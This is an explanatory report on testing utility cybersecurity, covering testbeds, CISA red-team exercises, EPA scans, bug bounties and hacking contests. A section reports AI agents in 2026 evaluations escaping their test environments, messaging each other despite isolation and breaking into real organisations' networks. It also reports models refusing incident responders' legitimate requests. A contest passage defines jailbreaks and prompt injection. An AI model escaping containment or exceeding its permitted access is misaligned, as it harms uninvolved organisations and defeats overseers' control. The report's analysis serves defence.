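Success on planted flaws probably overstates how easily AI finds real ones. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes another Booz Allen test, in which models scored near the maximum when researchers had planted the flaw, but all nine scored zero on a genuine, unfamiliar flaw in a large piece of software. One genuine flaw is a small sample, and the incidents of July 2026 suggest that models can sometimes do better.

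Realism matters most when testing the physical effects of an attack. An attacker reaches a PLC in much the same way in a laboratory as in a plant if both have the same equipment and settings. The physical effects then depend on the size of the tanks, the strength of the pipes, the safety instrumented system and how quickly somebody can reach a hand-operated valve. A simulator that leaves these out can show that an attacker would gain control but not how much harm would follow.

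### Tests that reached real organisations

In 2026, AI agents undergoing security tests broke out of their test environments and into the networks of real organisations. In July, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with an evaluation called ExploitGym, according to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) says that a model discovered new vulnerabilities, escaped the test environment and broke into another company's live network. The company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

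Anthropic disclosed separate cases the same month. Anadolu Agency reported that three Anthropic models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April.

Neither company operates infrastructure, and none of these accounts describes damage to a physical process. But Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, argues in POWER magazine that utilities should treat the incidents as near-misses. He notes that the attacks were side effects of the agents pursuing another goal, not attempts to harm anyone. His employer sells equipment and security services to utilities, but the comparison is sound. An agent trying to complete a test may cross the boundary between a testbed and a live pump unless something outside the agent enforces it.

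A utility that wants to use AI agents as testers is safest running them in a testbed that has no connection to the plant or the internet and uses passwords that don't work anywhere else. Telling the agents to stay within the permitted network is not enough, since OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and still exchanged messages. If a test needs an outside connection, the utility can route it through equipment that the agent cannot reconfigure and have a person watch it who can cut the link. Human approval of each physical action, as in Booz Allen's laboratory, also needs software to enforce it, like that of Mylonas and colleagues.

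SANS reports that when the team responding to the Hugging Face attack gave leading AI models data from the attack and asked for help reconstructing it, the models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish the team from an attacker. A utility that plans to rely on AI during an incident should test such requests in an exercise and keep a tool that it can use without the vendor's permission.

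## Authorised attacks, scans and surveys of working utilities

Testers who examine a working utility can find things that a testbed will not reveal, such as a forgotten modem or a password file that a former employee left on a shared drive, but they have to keep it running while they look.

### Why a live plant is harder to test than a website

A tester's mistake at a pumping station can leave a town without water pressure, and restarting the pump doesn't remove any contamination that low pressure let into the pipes. Websites are safer to test because the owner can give testers a copy to attack, and if they crash the real site by mistake, staff restart the server and customers lose access for a few minutes.

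Old equipment can also fail under a probe that office computers handle easily. Testers usually map an office network with an active scan, which sends messages to every address and records the replies. An old PLC may have one small processor for both its network messages and its pump program, so a burst of unfamiliar traffic can slow or crash it. Dragos' *SANS State of OT Security 2025* warns that conventional discovery tools often need active scans that can disrupt industrial processes. Dragos sells an alternative to those tools, but the hazard is real for a controller designed to receive messages only from SCADA.

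Repairs are slower too. A web team can install an update in the evening and remove it if something breaks. A PLC may have to stop controlling its pump while an engineer loads new software, so the update waits for planned maintenance, which may be months away. In The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026), John Strand, who owns a security company, says operators can't easily replace equipment that has run for decades, and in some cases can't isolate it from the rest of the network without serious operational problems.

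### Passive scans, penetration tests and red-team exercises

A passive scan examines a utility's public internet addresses without trying to break in. It carries almost no risk and can cover a thousand utilities at once, but it can't establish whether a suspected flaw can be exploited or what equipment lies behind it. In a penetration test, the testers try to exploit flaws in an agreed set of systems, which confirms that the flaws are real. A red-team exercise also tests the staff, so only a few people at the organisation know about it.

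Suppose a water utility has left its SCADA login page on the public internet, protected by an easily guessed password. A passive scan would list the page, and a penetration test would reveal the weak password. A red team might ignore the page, send an engineer a phishing e-mail, try to reach the pump controls from her computer and record whether anyone noticed.

### The EPA Inspector General's scan of drinking-water systems

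The largest of these inspections was a passive scan of 1,062 US drinking-water systems, which each serve at least 50,000 people and together serve over 193 million. The scan covered more than 75,000 internet addresses and 14,400 domain names, and the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Management Implication Report* (2024) gives its results for October 8, 2024.

| Result | Systems | Share of systems | People served |
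|---|---|---|---|
| Critical or high risk | 97 | 9% | 26.6 million |
| Medium or low risk | 211 | 20% | 82.7 million |
| The remainder, by subtraction | 754 | 71% | About 84 million |

The 308 systems with reported weaknesses served about 355,000 people each on average, and the other systems served about 111,000. Large utilities have more computers on the internet, and the scoring formula took account of how often a problem appeared, so the difference doesn't prove that they are more careless.

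The risk levels are also a poor guide to how many flaws could affect the water supply. The formula covered e-mail security and general IT upkeep as well as software vulnerabilities, so a utility could score badly even if none of its pumps were exposed. The inspectors put utilities in the medium and low group because they had "externally visible open portals", but a portal that leads to a control system could matter more than anything in the top group. The EPA Office of Inspector General warns that attackers could use the weaknesses to disrupt service or cause irreparable physical damage. That is possible, but the scan didn't try to exploit the weaknesses, so it can't show which ones would give an attacker access to the machinery.

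The scan also left out small utilities. Braham, the Minnesota city that lost its pump in the attacks of July 2026, would have been far below the threshold. Even at a large utility, the scan could have missed a PLC on a contractor's cellular modem.

### Inspections on site

EPA inspectors who visited water systems found weaknesses that an outside scan could not detect. According to the Inspector General's report, they found utilities that had never changed default passwords, shared one login among all staff, or failed to cut off former employees' access. By May 2024, the EPA had concluded that over 70 percent of the systems it inspected did not comply with the federal requirement for risk assessments and emergency plans.

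An earlier audit by the EPA Office of Inspector General (2022) found that only 19 percent of the water systems covered by this requirement had not certified that they had completed the documents. Those systems served 40 million people. This figure is lower than the inspectors' 70 percent partly because utilities certify themselves, whereas inspectors read the documents. The audit criticised the EPA for not reviewing the quality of the assessments and plans. The inspected systems may also have been worse than average, so the 70 percent shouldn't be applied to the whole country.

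Neither figure measures serious flaws, since a utility can have a poor emergency plan but a well-protected pump. Default passwords on controllers are much closer to serious flaws, but the Inspector General's report does not count them. It would also be hard to check whether utilities with bad results later suffer more attacks. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the EPA had no incident reporting system of its own and relied on CISA's.

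All these figures are for water utilities. Large power companies must meet binding cybersecurity standards that don't apply to water utilities, and emergency-call centres depend on different equipment and contractors. Official investigators examined a power company after the 2003 blackout and a 911 contractor after the 2014 outage, but both investigations began with a known failure, so they don't provide a rate to compare with the water figures.

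### CISA's red-team exercises

CISA runs red-team exercises for infrastructure operators that ask for them, and for federal agencies with or without their agreement. It has published accounts of several exercises without naming the organisations.

In most of these exercises, the testers took over the organisation's domain, the central directory that decides which accounts can log in to which computers. Whoever controls the domain can log in to nearly every office computer as almost any user. This doesn't automatically give access to the pumps, because a well-designed OT network has its own accounts and boundary.

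| Organisation and date of CISA's account | How far the testers got | What staff detected |
|---|---|---|
| Large infrastructure operator, February 2023 | Domain, and computers connected to two sensitive business systems | Nothing |
| Federal agency, July 2024 | Domain, its most sensitive servers, and a computer at a partner organisation | Nothing during the first phase |
| Infrastructure operator, November 2024 | Domain, data from OT devices, and an operator's display | Much of the activity on Linux computers, little on Windows |
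| Government-services organisation, August 2026 | Domain and cloud accounts | Nothing |
| Water utility, August 2026 | Domain, all employees' e-mail, and reportedly a server that leads to OT | The first break-in within minutes, and some later activity |

The first exercise in the table lasted three months in 2022. CISA (2023) describes the operator as having a "mature cyber posture", but the testers got in by sending tailored e-mails to seven people, two of whom responded. They later moved between sites across the country. They tried to reach two sensitive business systems, but ran out of time before reaching one, and multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity, often a code from the user's phone) blocked them from the other. Staff noticed nothing, even when the testers tried to provoke a response.

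The federal agency's defences failed in much the same way in 2023. CISA reports that a fault in one of the testers' tools sent 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic through the network in one afternoon, and the agency's security products didn't flag it. The testers also exploited the agency's trusted connections to other organisations. At one partner they cracked the password of an account that lacked the privileges to enter other computers. They used it to find a more powerful account at a second partner, cracked that password too, and entered a computer there. Many utilities have similar connections to their contractors, but few assessments cover those connections, because testers need permission from every organisation involved.

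### How close the testers came to the machinery

The exercise that CISA reported in November 2024 is the most informative about OT because the organisation eventually made its OT network a target. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes about three months of work by testers who began with no inside knowledge.

Their first attempt failed. They e-mailed 13 employees, one of whom ran the malicious files, but a security product that the testers didn't know about blocked them. It also raised an alert, which nobody read. The testers had been able to prepare for the organisation's other security product because they could find out from public information that it was in use. This is some evidence for defence in depth, since a layer is harder to evade if the attacker can't practise against it.

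The testers then got in through an old web server and took over the domain about two weeks later. From there they reached a database that received readings from OT devices and supplied them to monitoring dashboards. They could have altered this information, which the organisation used to make decisions. They also found an operator's saved password and used it to open a display for system status and alarms, but did not have time to find out what they could do with the display.

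They never found a path to the private network that held the OT devices, so the exercise did not show that an attacker could change the physical process or disable its protection. It came much closer to showing that an attacker could mislead the operators. Someone who can alter dashboard readings may be able to hide a real problem, although the operators might have had other instruments to check against.

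This outcome needs careful interpretation because the test differed from a real attack in ways that helped each side. After CISA warned the organisation about the flaw in the web server, staff spent several weeks removing the testers, who were left with a foothold on only four computers. The organisation and the testers eventually agreed that the defenders would watch and report without blocking anything. A real intruder would not have had that help, but also wouldn't have reported the flaw or stopped after three months.

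### The two exercises of August 2026

CISA's latest published exercises allow a fairer comparison, because its testers used nearly identical methods against two organisations at the same time. WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) reports that one was a government-services organisation and the other a water and wastewater utility.

The government-services organisation never noticed the attack. Thousands of routine alerts had overwhelmed its security staff, who worked in disconnected teams and weren't sure who had the authority to act. At the utility, staff took 2, 10 and 20 minutes to isolate the three computers that the testers had entered by e-mail. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, attributes the utility's faster response to staff knowing what normal activity looks like and having permission to act quickly,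 rather than to a larger budget. A comparison of two organisations can't prove this explanation, but the same problems with alerts and divided authority had appeared at the federal agency.

*CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) quotes CISA's statement that the testers took full control of the domain at both organisations, but the two results differed more than this suggests. According to GRC Report, the fast response at the second organisation forced CISA to switch to an "assumed breach", in which the testers continue from inside the network as if an earlier attack had succeeded. The utility's staff had defeated the opening attack, but the exercise then showed that an intruder who got past them by another route could still take over the office network, partly because staff had stored passwords in readable text and some accounts lacked multifactor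 authentication.

Accounts differ on how close the testers came to the utility's pumps. WaterISAC reports that staff blocked an attempt to reach the control network. *A Water Utility Caught CISA's Red Team in Two Minutes*, from the security vendor Trout, reports that the testers took over the OT jump server, a computer that staff must log in to before they can enter a protected network. The two accounts are compatible if the testers took over the jump server and the defenders stopped them at the next step. In that case, only one layer of defence remained between the testers and the controls, and it worked because staff were watching.

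### Flaws that recur

The most consistent finding is passwords stored in readable text, which CISA's testers found at the 2022 operator, the federal agency, the operator in the November 2024 report and the water utility. At the federal agency, two accounts in a former employee's password file had broad administrative rights and passwords that nobody had changed for over eight years.

CISA (2025) found the same weakness without an attack, during a threat hunt, which is a search of a network for signs that an intruder is already there. CISA and the US Coast Guard carried out the hunt at an organisation with OT. They found no intruder, but they did find insecurely stored passwords, administrator passwords shared across many workstations, poor separation between office computers and OT, and insufficient logging. The insufficient logging makes the absence of an intruder less certain, because an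 intruder's traces may never have been recorded.

Poor monitoring is almost as common. In the November 2024 exercise, the testers created new administrator accounts, but the alert for this was switched off. In another trial, they ran a harmless imitation of ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays) on nine employees' computers. Two people reported it, and five probably just restarted their machines.

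These organisations aren't a random sample. Most had asked for the exercise, which suggests they cared about security more than average, and CISA may prefer to publish cases with clear lessons. But CISA says in its November 2024 account that its testers gain access to the central directory in most engagements and that few defenders can secure and monitor it well, so the published cases are unlikely to be unusually bad.

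Most of the recurring flaws are not serious by themselves. A readable password on an office computer becomes dangerous only when it gives access to something that controls or displays the process. Red-team exercises are valuable because they can trace the whole path from the office computer to the process, which neither a scan nor a severity score can do. But testers on a live system usually stop before the last step, for safety or lack of time. A utility can finish the work on a testbed by giving the testers the access they gained in the exercise and letting them attack a copy of the PLC and its safety controller.

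### Whether repair follows

Before the November 2024 exercise, the organisation's security team had warned management that the old web server's software was outdated and insecure, but management accepted the risk. The team then set up a vulnerability disclosure programme, and a participant exploited the software to break in. That persuaded management to support a protective filter in front of the server, but staff set it to record attacks without blocking them. CISA's testers later got in through a hidden page on the server that let them run commands. The organisation believed that an earlier participant in the disclosure programme had probably left it there.

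By then staff, an outside researcher and a federal red team had each found the problem. After CISA's formal notice, the organisation took the website off the public internet but left the server running, and it did not declare an incident until a week later. More testing would not have helped much, because the organisation already knew about the flaw and lacked a manager who would insist on a working repair.

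The federal agency was also slow, taking more than two weeks to install an existing patch after the testers promptly told it about the unpatched server they had used to get in. The delay was risky because an unknown third party was exploiting the same vulnerability at around that time. The agency did not investigate the affected servers thoroughly either.

In one clear success, the testers and the organisation discovered that the alert for new administrator accounts was off. Staff switched it on, the testers repeated the action, and the alert appeared on the monitoring screen. This took little effort and gave much better evidence than a promise to fix the problem. A utility could require this retest in every testing contract, so that a finding stays open until the original attack fails on a second attempt.

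Some repairs are delayed because they would disrupt operations. When defenders in the November 2024 exercise discovered the testers on a central management server, a real response would have meant shutting the server down and interrupting hundreds of systems. Utility managers face a harder choice, because they may have to stop a treatment process to remove an intruder who hasn't yet done any damage. That decision is easier if staff can run the plant by hand.

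### What surveys add

Few inspections test whether staff could run a whole plant manually for days, so the best available figures come from surveys. The blog The IT Nerd reports that only 15 percent of respondents to a SANS Institute survey said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. The blog took the figure from a November 17, 2026 report by the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, which had taken it from SANS. It does not give the survey's year, sponsor or number of respondents.

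The most likely source is the survey that the SANS Institute presented a week earlier, on November 10, at a commercially sponsored event, *SANS 2026 State of ICS/OT Security Survey Insights* (2026), though only the dates suggest this. The previous year's survey had over 330 respondents in energy, manufacturing, water, oil and gas, transport and other sectors, according to *5 Critical Takeaways from the 2025 SANS State of OT Security* (2025) by Dragos, a sponsor. If the 15 percent came from a random sample of that size, sampling error means the true figure could be anywhere from about 11 to 19 percent. Who responded probably matters more, since people who answer a security survey are not typical of small utilities with no security staff.

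An older figure, from 2023, sounds much better, with 56 percent of respondents telling the SANS Institute that they had a documented and exercised plan for running their industrial engineering systems in a reduced or manual capacity during a cyber incident. The two results don't conflict, because a plan for reduced operation may work for one shift and fail on the third day, when the people turning valves by hand need sleep. The longer test is more relevant because many incidents last more than two days. SANS Institute's *SANS 2025 State of ICS/OT Security Survey* (2025) found that organisations contained 60 percent of incidents within 48 hours, but nearly 20 percent took over a month to put right. Many of these incidents would not have required manual operation, but a utility can't count on avoiding the ones that do.

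Surveys are less reliable on how often attacks happen. In the 2025 SANS survey, 22 percent of organisations reported a cybersecurity incident in the past year. TechRepublic's *Industrial Systems Under Siege* reports that 77 percent of OT environments had suffered breaches, based on a survey the Ponemon Institute conducted for Siemens Energy. Different periods, definitions and respondents could explain most of the gap, and both surveys had sponsors that sell security. A utility shouldn't rely on either number to estimate its own risk.

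SANS also found that organisations detected nearly half of their incidents within 24 hours, but this figure can't include incidents that nobody detected, since survey respondents can only report those they know about. SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report* relays an estimate by Dragos that fewer than 10 percent of OT networks worldwide have network monitoring. Dragos sells such monitoring, but its estimate fits CISA's exercises, in which three of the five organisations noticed nothing while the testers took over their domains.

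Practice seems to help, though the survey evidence is weak. Dragos calculates that organisations which rehearse realistic OT incidents are 1.7 times as likely to report strong preparedness for new threats. But respondents reported both their rehearsals and their preparedness themselves, and a well-funded utility is likely to rehearse more and feel more confident. The water utility that isolated three computers within 20 minutes is better evidence of preparedness, because CISA's testers were there to time the response.

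### Exercises that include AI

CISA's account of November 2024 mentions no AI controller, and its other exercises targeted domains, business systems and office computers. These exercises therefore provide no direct evidence of how an AI that sets chemical doses would behave during a break-in, or whether its safety gate would hold.

The OT database in the November 2024 exercise sat outside the network that held the OT devices, much like the exported data that AI should preferably use under the joint guidance of December 2025. The testers could have altered its contents. One-way transfer would still have protected the pumps, but an AI adviser that read the database would have based its recommendations on false figures. An operator who checked those recommendations on the dashboards would have seen the same false figures. This is the common-cause failure that defeated the conventional gate in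 Xia's simulation.

A utility could test for this without endangering the plant. It would run a second copy of the AI on a duplicate of the live data, with the copy's output disconnected from all equipment. The red team would then alter the duplicate data, but only in ways its access would have let it alter the real database. Staff could count how many dangerous recommendations the AI produced, how many the safety gate released, and how many an operator approved.

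## What bug bounty records show

A bug bounty invites hundreds of outsiders to search for flaws simultaneously and pays only those who find one, whereas a red team examines one organisation at a time. The US government has run bounties since 2016 and published some of the results, nearly all of which concern websites.

### From scope to repair

Suppose a water utility opens a bug bounty. It first publishes a scope, which lists what researchers may test and how. The scope includes the website where customers pay their bills but excludes the pumps and the SCADA system that controls them, because testing them live is risky. The utility also gives researchers legal permission to test and promises not to take legal action against anyone who follows the rules. Without these protections, a well-meaning researcher could be prosecuted for testing someone else's computer.

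A researcher notices that changing one digit in the address of a utility's web page brings up another customer's bill, and she sends in a report with the steps to reproduce it. The utility's staff, or a company they hire, triage the report by following her steps, deciding whether the flaw is real and in scope, and grading its severity. They also check for duplicates, since programmes usually pay only the first person to report a flaw. If her report passes, the utility pays her, say, $500. A programmer repairs the website, and someone repeats the original steps to confirm that they no longer work.

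A researcher might find a pump display that anyone on the internet can open but that is outside the bounty's scope. The bounty would pay him nothing, and he might be afraid to report it. A vulnerability disclosure policy can accept his report while still forbidding him to touch the controls.

Fixing the reported flaws takes the most preparation. According to the U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*, the Pentagon kept a team on standby during its first bounty to fix flaws as reports arrived. It held daily calls with everyone affected and had agreed in advance how to respond if somebody attacked a system outside the bounty's scope. A small utility might find it easier to pay a $500 bounty than to staff such a team.

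### Hack the Pentagon

That first bounty, Hack the Pentagon, ran from April 18 to May 12, 2016 and covered five public websites. The Department of Defense hired HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for other organisations, to recruit researchers and sort their reports. The department's *Hack the Pentagon Fact Sheet* (2016) gives the results. The 1,410 participants sent 1,189 reports, the first 13 minutes after the start. The department accepted 138 as valid and unique. It spent $150,000, about half of which went to the researchers.

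The bounties therefore cost about $540 per accepted flaw, and the whole contract cost about $1,090 per flaw. The department estimated that an outside firm would have charged more than $1 million for a comparable audit. Ash Carter, then Secretary of Defense, repeated the comparison in an article reproduced by the Belfer Center and added that the department had fixed all 138 flaws within about a month of the pilot's end.

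The figure of $1,090 leaves out the salaries of the department's staff, who ran the daily calls and made the repairs. It also leaves out most of the researchers' work. Only about 250 of the 1,410 participants reported anything, and more than 1,000 reports were invalid or duplicates, so many people went unpaid. A utility that pays per flaw benefits from this unpaid work but can't count on it continuing.

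The $1 million is only an estimate, because the department never commissioned the audit. Nobody knows how many of the 138 flaws a hired firm would have found, or what it would have found that the crowd missed. The U.S. Digital Service reports that earlier penetration tests had missed all 138. This is good evidence that a crowd adds something to professional testing, but weaker evidence that a crowd is better, since another professional team would probably also have found flaws that the earlier ones missed.

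Bounties also became more expensive. By October 2022 the Pentagon was telling its departments to expect to pay $250,000 to $800,000 per bounty, according to the Defense Digital Service's *Hack the Pentagon & Bug Bounty 101* (2022). At those prices, a bounty that found 138 flaws would cost about $1,800 to $5,800 per flaw. Larger or more difficult targets may explain some of the increase.

The fact sheet does not grade the 138 flaws by severity, which is the most important omission for a utility. The five websites, among them defense.gov, published news and other media, and none controlled a physical process. The cost of finding a flaw that would be serious at a water plant therefore can't be calculated from this programme.

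### Severity counts in later programmes

Some later programmes published severity counts, though in different ways.

| Programme | Reports received | Flaws accepted | Paid to researchers | Official severity count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack the Pentagon, 2016 | 1,189 | 138 | About $75,000 | Not given |
| Pentagon disclosure policy, from November 2016 | Nearly 3,000 | Not given | Nothing | More than 100 high or critical |
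| Hack DHS, first phase, 2021–2022 | Not given | 122 | $125,600 | 27 critical |
| Hack U.S., July 2022 | 648 | 349 "actionable" | $110,000, including bonuses | Not given |

The Pentagon's disclosure policy pays no rewards, but it is always open and covers all of the department's public websites and applications. The U.S. Digital Service's *Hacking the Pentagon* reports that more than 600 researchers used it in its early period. More than 100 of their reports, about 3 to 4 percent of the total, described high or critical flaws, including ways to run their own code on the department's sites and to get past a login.

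Hack DHS was the Department of Homeland Security's first bug bounty. More than 450 vetted researchers took part in its first phase, according to The Record's *First phase of 'Hack DHS' finds over 120 vulnerabilities*, and the department rated 22 percent of their findings critical. Nextgov's *'Hack DHS' Program Identifies 122 Vulnerabilities Across Networks* (2022) reports a maximum reward of $5,000 and a total payout that averages about $1,030 per flaw. The 22 percent is a share of confirmed flaws, so it can't be compared with the disclosure policy's 3 to 4 percent, which is a share of all submissions.

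For one week in July 2022, Hack U.S. offered rewards under the Pentagon's disclosure policy, but only for high and critical flaws. The Record's *Pentagon bug bounty program turns up nearly 350 vulnerabilities* quotes an official who said only that "numerous" reports would have been critical. The most common flaw was information disclosure, in which a system reveals data it should keep private. The rewards attracted new people, and HackerOne's *Announcing the Results of Hack U.S.* reports that 139 of the 267 researchers were new to the Pentagon's disclosure programme.

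A flaw's grade can also understate what an attacker could do by combining it with others. In late 2016, 371 researchers registered for a bounty on the Army's recruiting websites and found 118 flaws. Some of these could have led to a serious breach if combined, according to the U.S. Digital Service's *Hack the Pentagon*. A programme that grades and pays for each flaw separately gives researchers little reason to look for combinations. A utility should pay extra for combinations, because an attacker usually needs several flaws to get from an office computer to a pump.

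American states have also tried bounties. Maryland's program again tested websites. It began with 12 of the state's web assets and then opened all its public ones to researchers, who found more than 40 exploitable flaws, according to the Maryland Department of Information Technology's *State of Maryland Launches Widest-Reaching State-Level Bug Bounty Program in the U.S.* (2024).

Contractors are harder to cover with a disclosure policy. The Pentagon ran a year-long pilot that extended its policy to companies in its supply chain. The Record reports that the pilot grew from 14 companies to 41 entities with 348 systems, out of an estimated 100,000 to 300,000 companies that contract directly with the department. Water utilities have the same problem on a smaller scale. Third parties had set up similar networks for several victims of the July 2026 attacks, and a policy limited to a utility's own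 systems might not have covered those networks.

### The plan for a bounty on facility controls

The Pentagon has come closest to a government bounty on physical control systems. In January 2017 it let 80 vetted researchers attack an internal system that moves files between sensitive networks. They spent more than 2,500 hours on it and found what the U.S. Digital Service calls "extremely critical issues". They broke in within hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, which puts the three-year contract for such exercises at $4 million. The system did not control physical equipment, but the exercise showed that a bounty could work on a system too sensitive to open to everyone.

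A 2018 contract, announced by HackerOne, then let the department also run bounties on hardware and physical systems. The 2022 guide from the Defense Digital Service, the office that ran Hack the Pentagon, lists SCADA, building automation, and fire and water systems as possible bounty targets. It recommends testing industrial controls outside production and cites the F-15 fighter as an example of equipment that researchers tested in person.

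In January 2023 the Pentagon published a draft plan for a bug bounty on the network that runs its buildings. The network includes heating, utilities, fire protection and physical security, according to SecurityWeek's *Hack the Pentagon 3.0 Bug Bounty Program to Focus on Facility Control Systems*, and MeriTalk reports that it mixes office technology with OT. A contractor would choose trusted researchers, possibly only Americans, who would have at most 72 hours on site. That is a short time for a complicated target, given that researchers in the 2017 exercise spent an average of 31 hours each on a single file-transfer system.

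The department does not appear to have published any results from this bounty or confirmed that it took place. The Hack the Pentagon team later started a pilot of continuous bounties with invited researchers. *Continuous Bounty*, an announcement from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), describes the pilot but is not evidence that anyone tested the building controls. In April 2025, resignations emptied the Defense Digital Service. A spokesperson suggested that CDAO would absorb its work, according to Republic World's *Pentagon Innovation Unit Collapses as Staff Resigns Due to DOGE*.

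The test may have happened in secret, since publishing a list of flaws in the Pentagon's fire alarms would be dangerous. None of these programmes has published a count of flaws that paid outsiders found in a working physical control system.

### Contests on industrial software

Some evidence on industrial products comes from Pwn2Own, a series of hacking contests run by the Zero Day Initiative. The Initiative is part of the security company Trend Micro and buys reports of unknown flaws. Contestants prepare an attack in advance and have limited time to make it work in front of the organisers. The product's maker then receives details of the flaw and has 120 days to produce a fix.

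The Miami contest of April 2022 covered only industrial software. According to Security Affairs, the targets included SCADA servers, operator displays and gateways that carry data between control systems, and 11 participants made 32 attempts. Two attempts failed, eight relied at least partly on flaws that had already been reported, and the other 22 used only new ones. *Pwn2Own Miami 2022 Results* (Childs, 2022) lists 26 new flaws and $400,000 in prizes, or about $15,400 per flaw. That is far more than the Pentagon paid, but each winner had to deliver a working attack on a product that may run in many plants.

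Taking control of a product usually earned $20,000, while making a server stop responding earned $5,000. Other things being equal, this order makes sense, because an attacker who controls a server can also stop it. But the order reflects damage to the software, and the $5,000 flaw could be serious if operators rely on that server to see their tank levels. The largest prize, $40,000, went to a team that bypassed the check for trusted applications in OPC UA .NET Standard, software for exchanging industrial data. A flaw in shared software like this can affect many products at once, so finding it before an attacker does is especially valuable.

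People enter the contest when they already have an attack that works, and nobody counts the researchers who tried a product at home and gave up, so the 94 percent success rate (30 of 32 attempts) doesn't measure how many industrial products are easy to break into. The contest also tested software that wasn't connected to a plant, so it could not show whether a safety instrumented system would have prevented harm.

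Hackers tested vendors' products again in February 2023 at Pwn2Own Miami, which paid out $180,000 (SoS-VO, *Hackers Earn $180,000 for ICS Exploits at Pwn2Own Miami 2023*). A team from the security company Claroty succeeded in all ten of its attempts (Childs, 2023, *Pwn2Own Miami 2023*). The industrial edition of Pwn2Own then seems to have stopped, since in July 2026 the newest posts the Zero Day Initiative had filed under industrial control were still from 2023.

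### What counts as a finding in an AI system

The organisers have since added AI targets. The Zero Day Initiative's *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (2026) lists separate categories for AI databases, coding agents and programs that run models on a user's own computer.

People can disagree about whether an AI's strange answer is a security flaw, whereas a website that shows a customer a stranger's bill clearly has one. The rules for coding agents at the October 2026 contest in Ireland base the decision on what the agent does. A contestant must attack through something the agent would meet in ordinary use, such as a web page or a code repository. Childs (2026) explains in *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* that a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its own rules, is out of scope if its output crosses no security boundary. A prompt injection could therefore win a prize if it makes the agent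 run a forbidden command, but not if it only makes the agent write something rude.

The Pentagon has used a much broader definition. In January 2025 the CDAO reported on a crowdsourced test of language models for military medicine, in which more than 200 clinicians and health analysts used three models to summarise clinical notes and give medical advice. They recorded over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases. This number isn't comparable with the 138 flaws of 2016, because a potential bias is a judgement about an answer, whereas staff had confirmed each of the 138 and removed duplicates.

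Utilities need both approaches. For an AI that can reach equipment, the contest's rule works well if the boundary becomes the safety gate or the plant's limits. A researcher should earn a reward for getting a dangerous command released on a testbed, whatever wording they used. An AI that answers emergency calls gives no commands, so researchers have to look for wrong judgements. A programme could pay for any realistic call from a person in danger that the system treats as routine, and have trained call takers decide which calls qualify.

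### The economics of paying outsiders

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) provides a better comparison than the Pentagon's, which set its bounty against a hypothetical audit. The study covers three years of payments for security flaws in the Chrome and Firefox web browsers. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 Chrome flaws, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 Firefox flaws. The rewarded flaws made up 28 percent of the security flaws that Google fixed in Chrome over that period and 24 percent of those that Mozilla fixed in Firefox.

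Each programme cost about $190,000 a year, roughly as much as one security engineer, who would probably have found fewer flaws. This is good evidence that bounties can be cheap for a company that already has a large security team. However, about three quarters of the fixed flaws came from other sources, so the study does not support replacing staff with a bounty. Rewards are also only part of the cost, because the companies' engineers had to check and repair everything.

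Returns tend to fall as a programme ages. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues studied public programmes on HackerOne in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2017), and found that a researcher's chance of finding another flaw in the same programme falls too fast for higher rewards to compensate. Suppose a researcher needs 10 hours to find her first flaw in a utility's website, 20 for the second and 40 for the third. If each flaw pays $500, her earnings drop from $50 an hour to $12.50. A new programme offers $50 an hour again, so she has a strong reason to switch.

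Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for Good*, also found that programmes on HackerOne receive fewer valid reports as they get older. But they did not find a statistically significant loss of reports when new programmes opened, so researchers' movement between programmes may matter less than the incentive suggests. They estimated that a 10 percent increase in rewards brings only 1 to 2 percent more valid reports, because many researchers have other motives, such as reputation or curiosity.

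A utility can't easily tell whether the fall in reports means that few flaws remain or that the people looking for them have lost interest.

### Estimating what nobody found

None of these programmes can measure how many flaws it missed. The Pentagon's researchers found 138 flaws on five websites, which would be an excellent result if there were 150 in total and a poor one if there were 2,000. Without that total, a high count could reflect either skilled researchers or a badly built target.

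Two independent groups can provide a rough estimate. Suppose a utility gives the same testbed to both. Group A finds 40 flaws and group B finds 30, of which 12 are the same. B therefore found 12 of A's 40 flaws, or 30 percent. If B was equally likely to find any flaw, its 30 flaws should be about 30 percent of the total:

total = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

Together the groups found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, so about 42 remain unfound. Ecologists count fish the same way, by marking some, releasing them and checking how many turn up in the next catch. Because the groups had only 12 flaws in common, chance alone could put the true total anywhere from about 70 to 140.

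A larger error arises because some flaws are much harder to find than others. In the following example, the system has 200 flaws, and both groups get, on average, exactly the results above.

| Kind of flaw | Number | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 24 | 18 | 10.8 |
| Hard | 160 | 16 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Total | 200 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

The formula still gives 100, but 142 flaws remain instead of 42, and nearly all of them are hard to find. Both groups tend to find the same easy flaws, and this overlap makes the search look more complete than it is. The estimate is therefore best read as a minimum. It can be too high only if the groups divide the work, for example if one tests the operator's display while the other tests the network.

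Bounty programmes already collect some of the data needed to estimate how many flaws researchers missed, because a duplicate report shows that two people found the same flaw. But duplicates are a nuisance to the people who sort reports, and the Pentagon's fact sheet doesn't separate them from invalid reports. If the Pentagon had published how many researchers found each flaw, others could have made at least a rough estimate. A utility could ask for this count in its contract at little cost.

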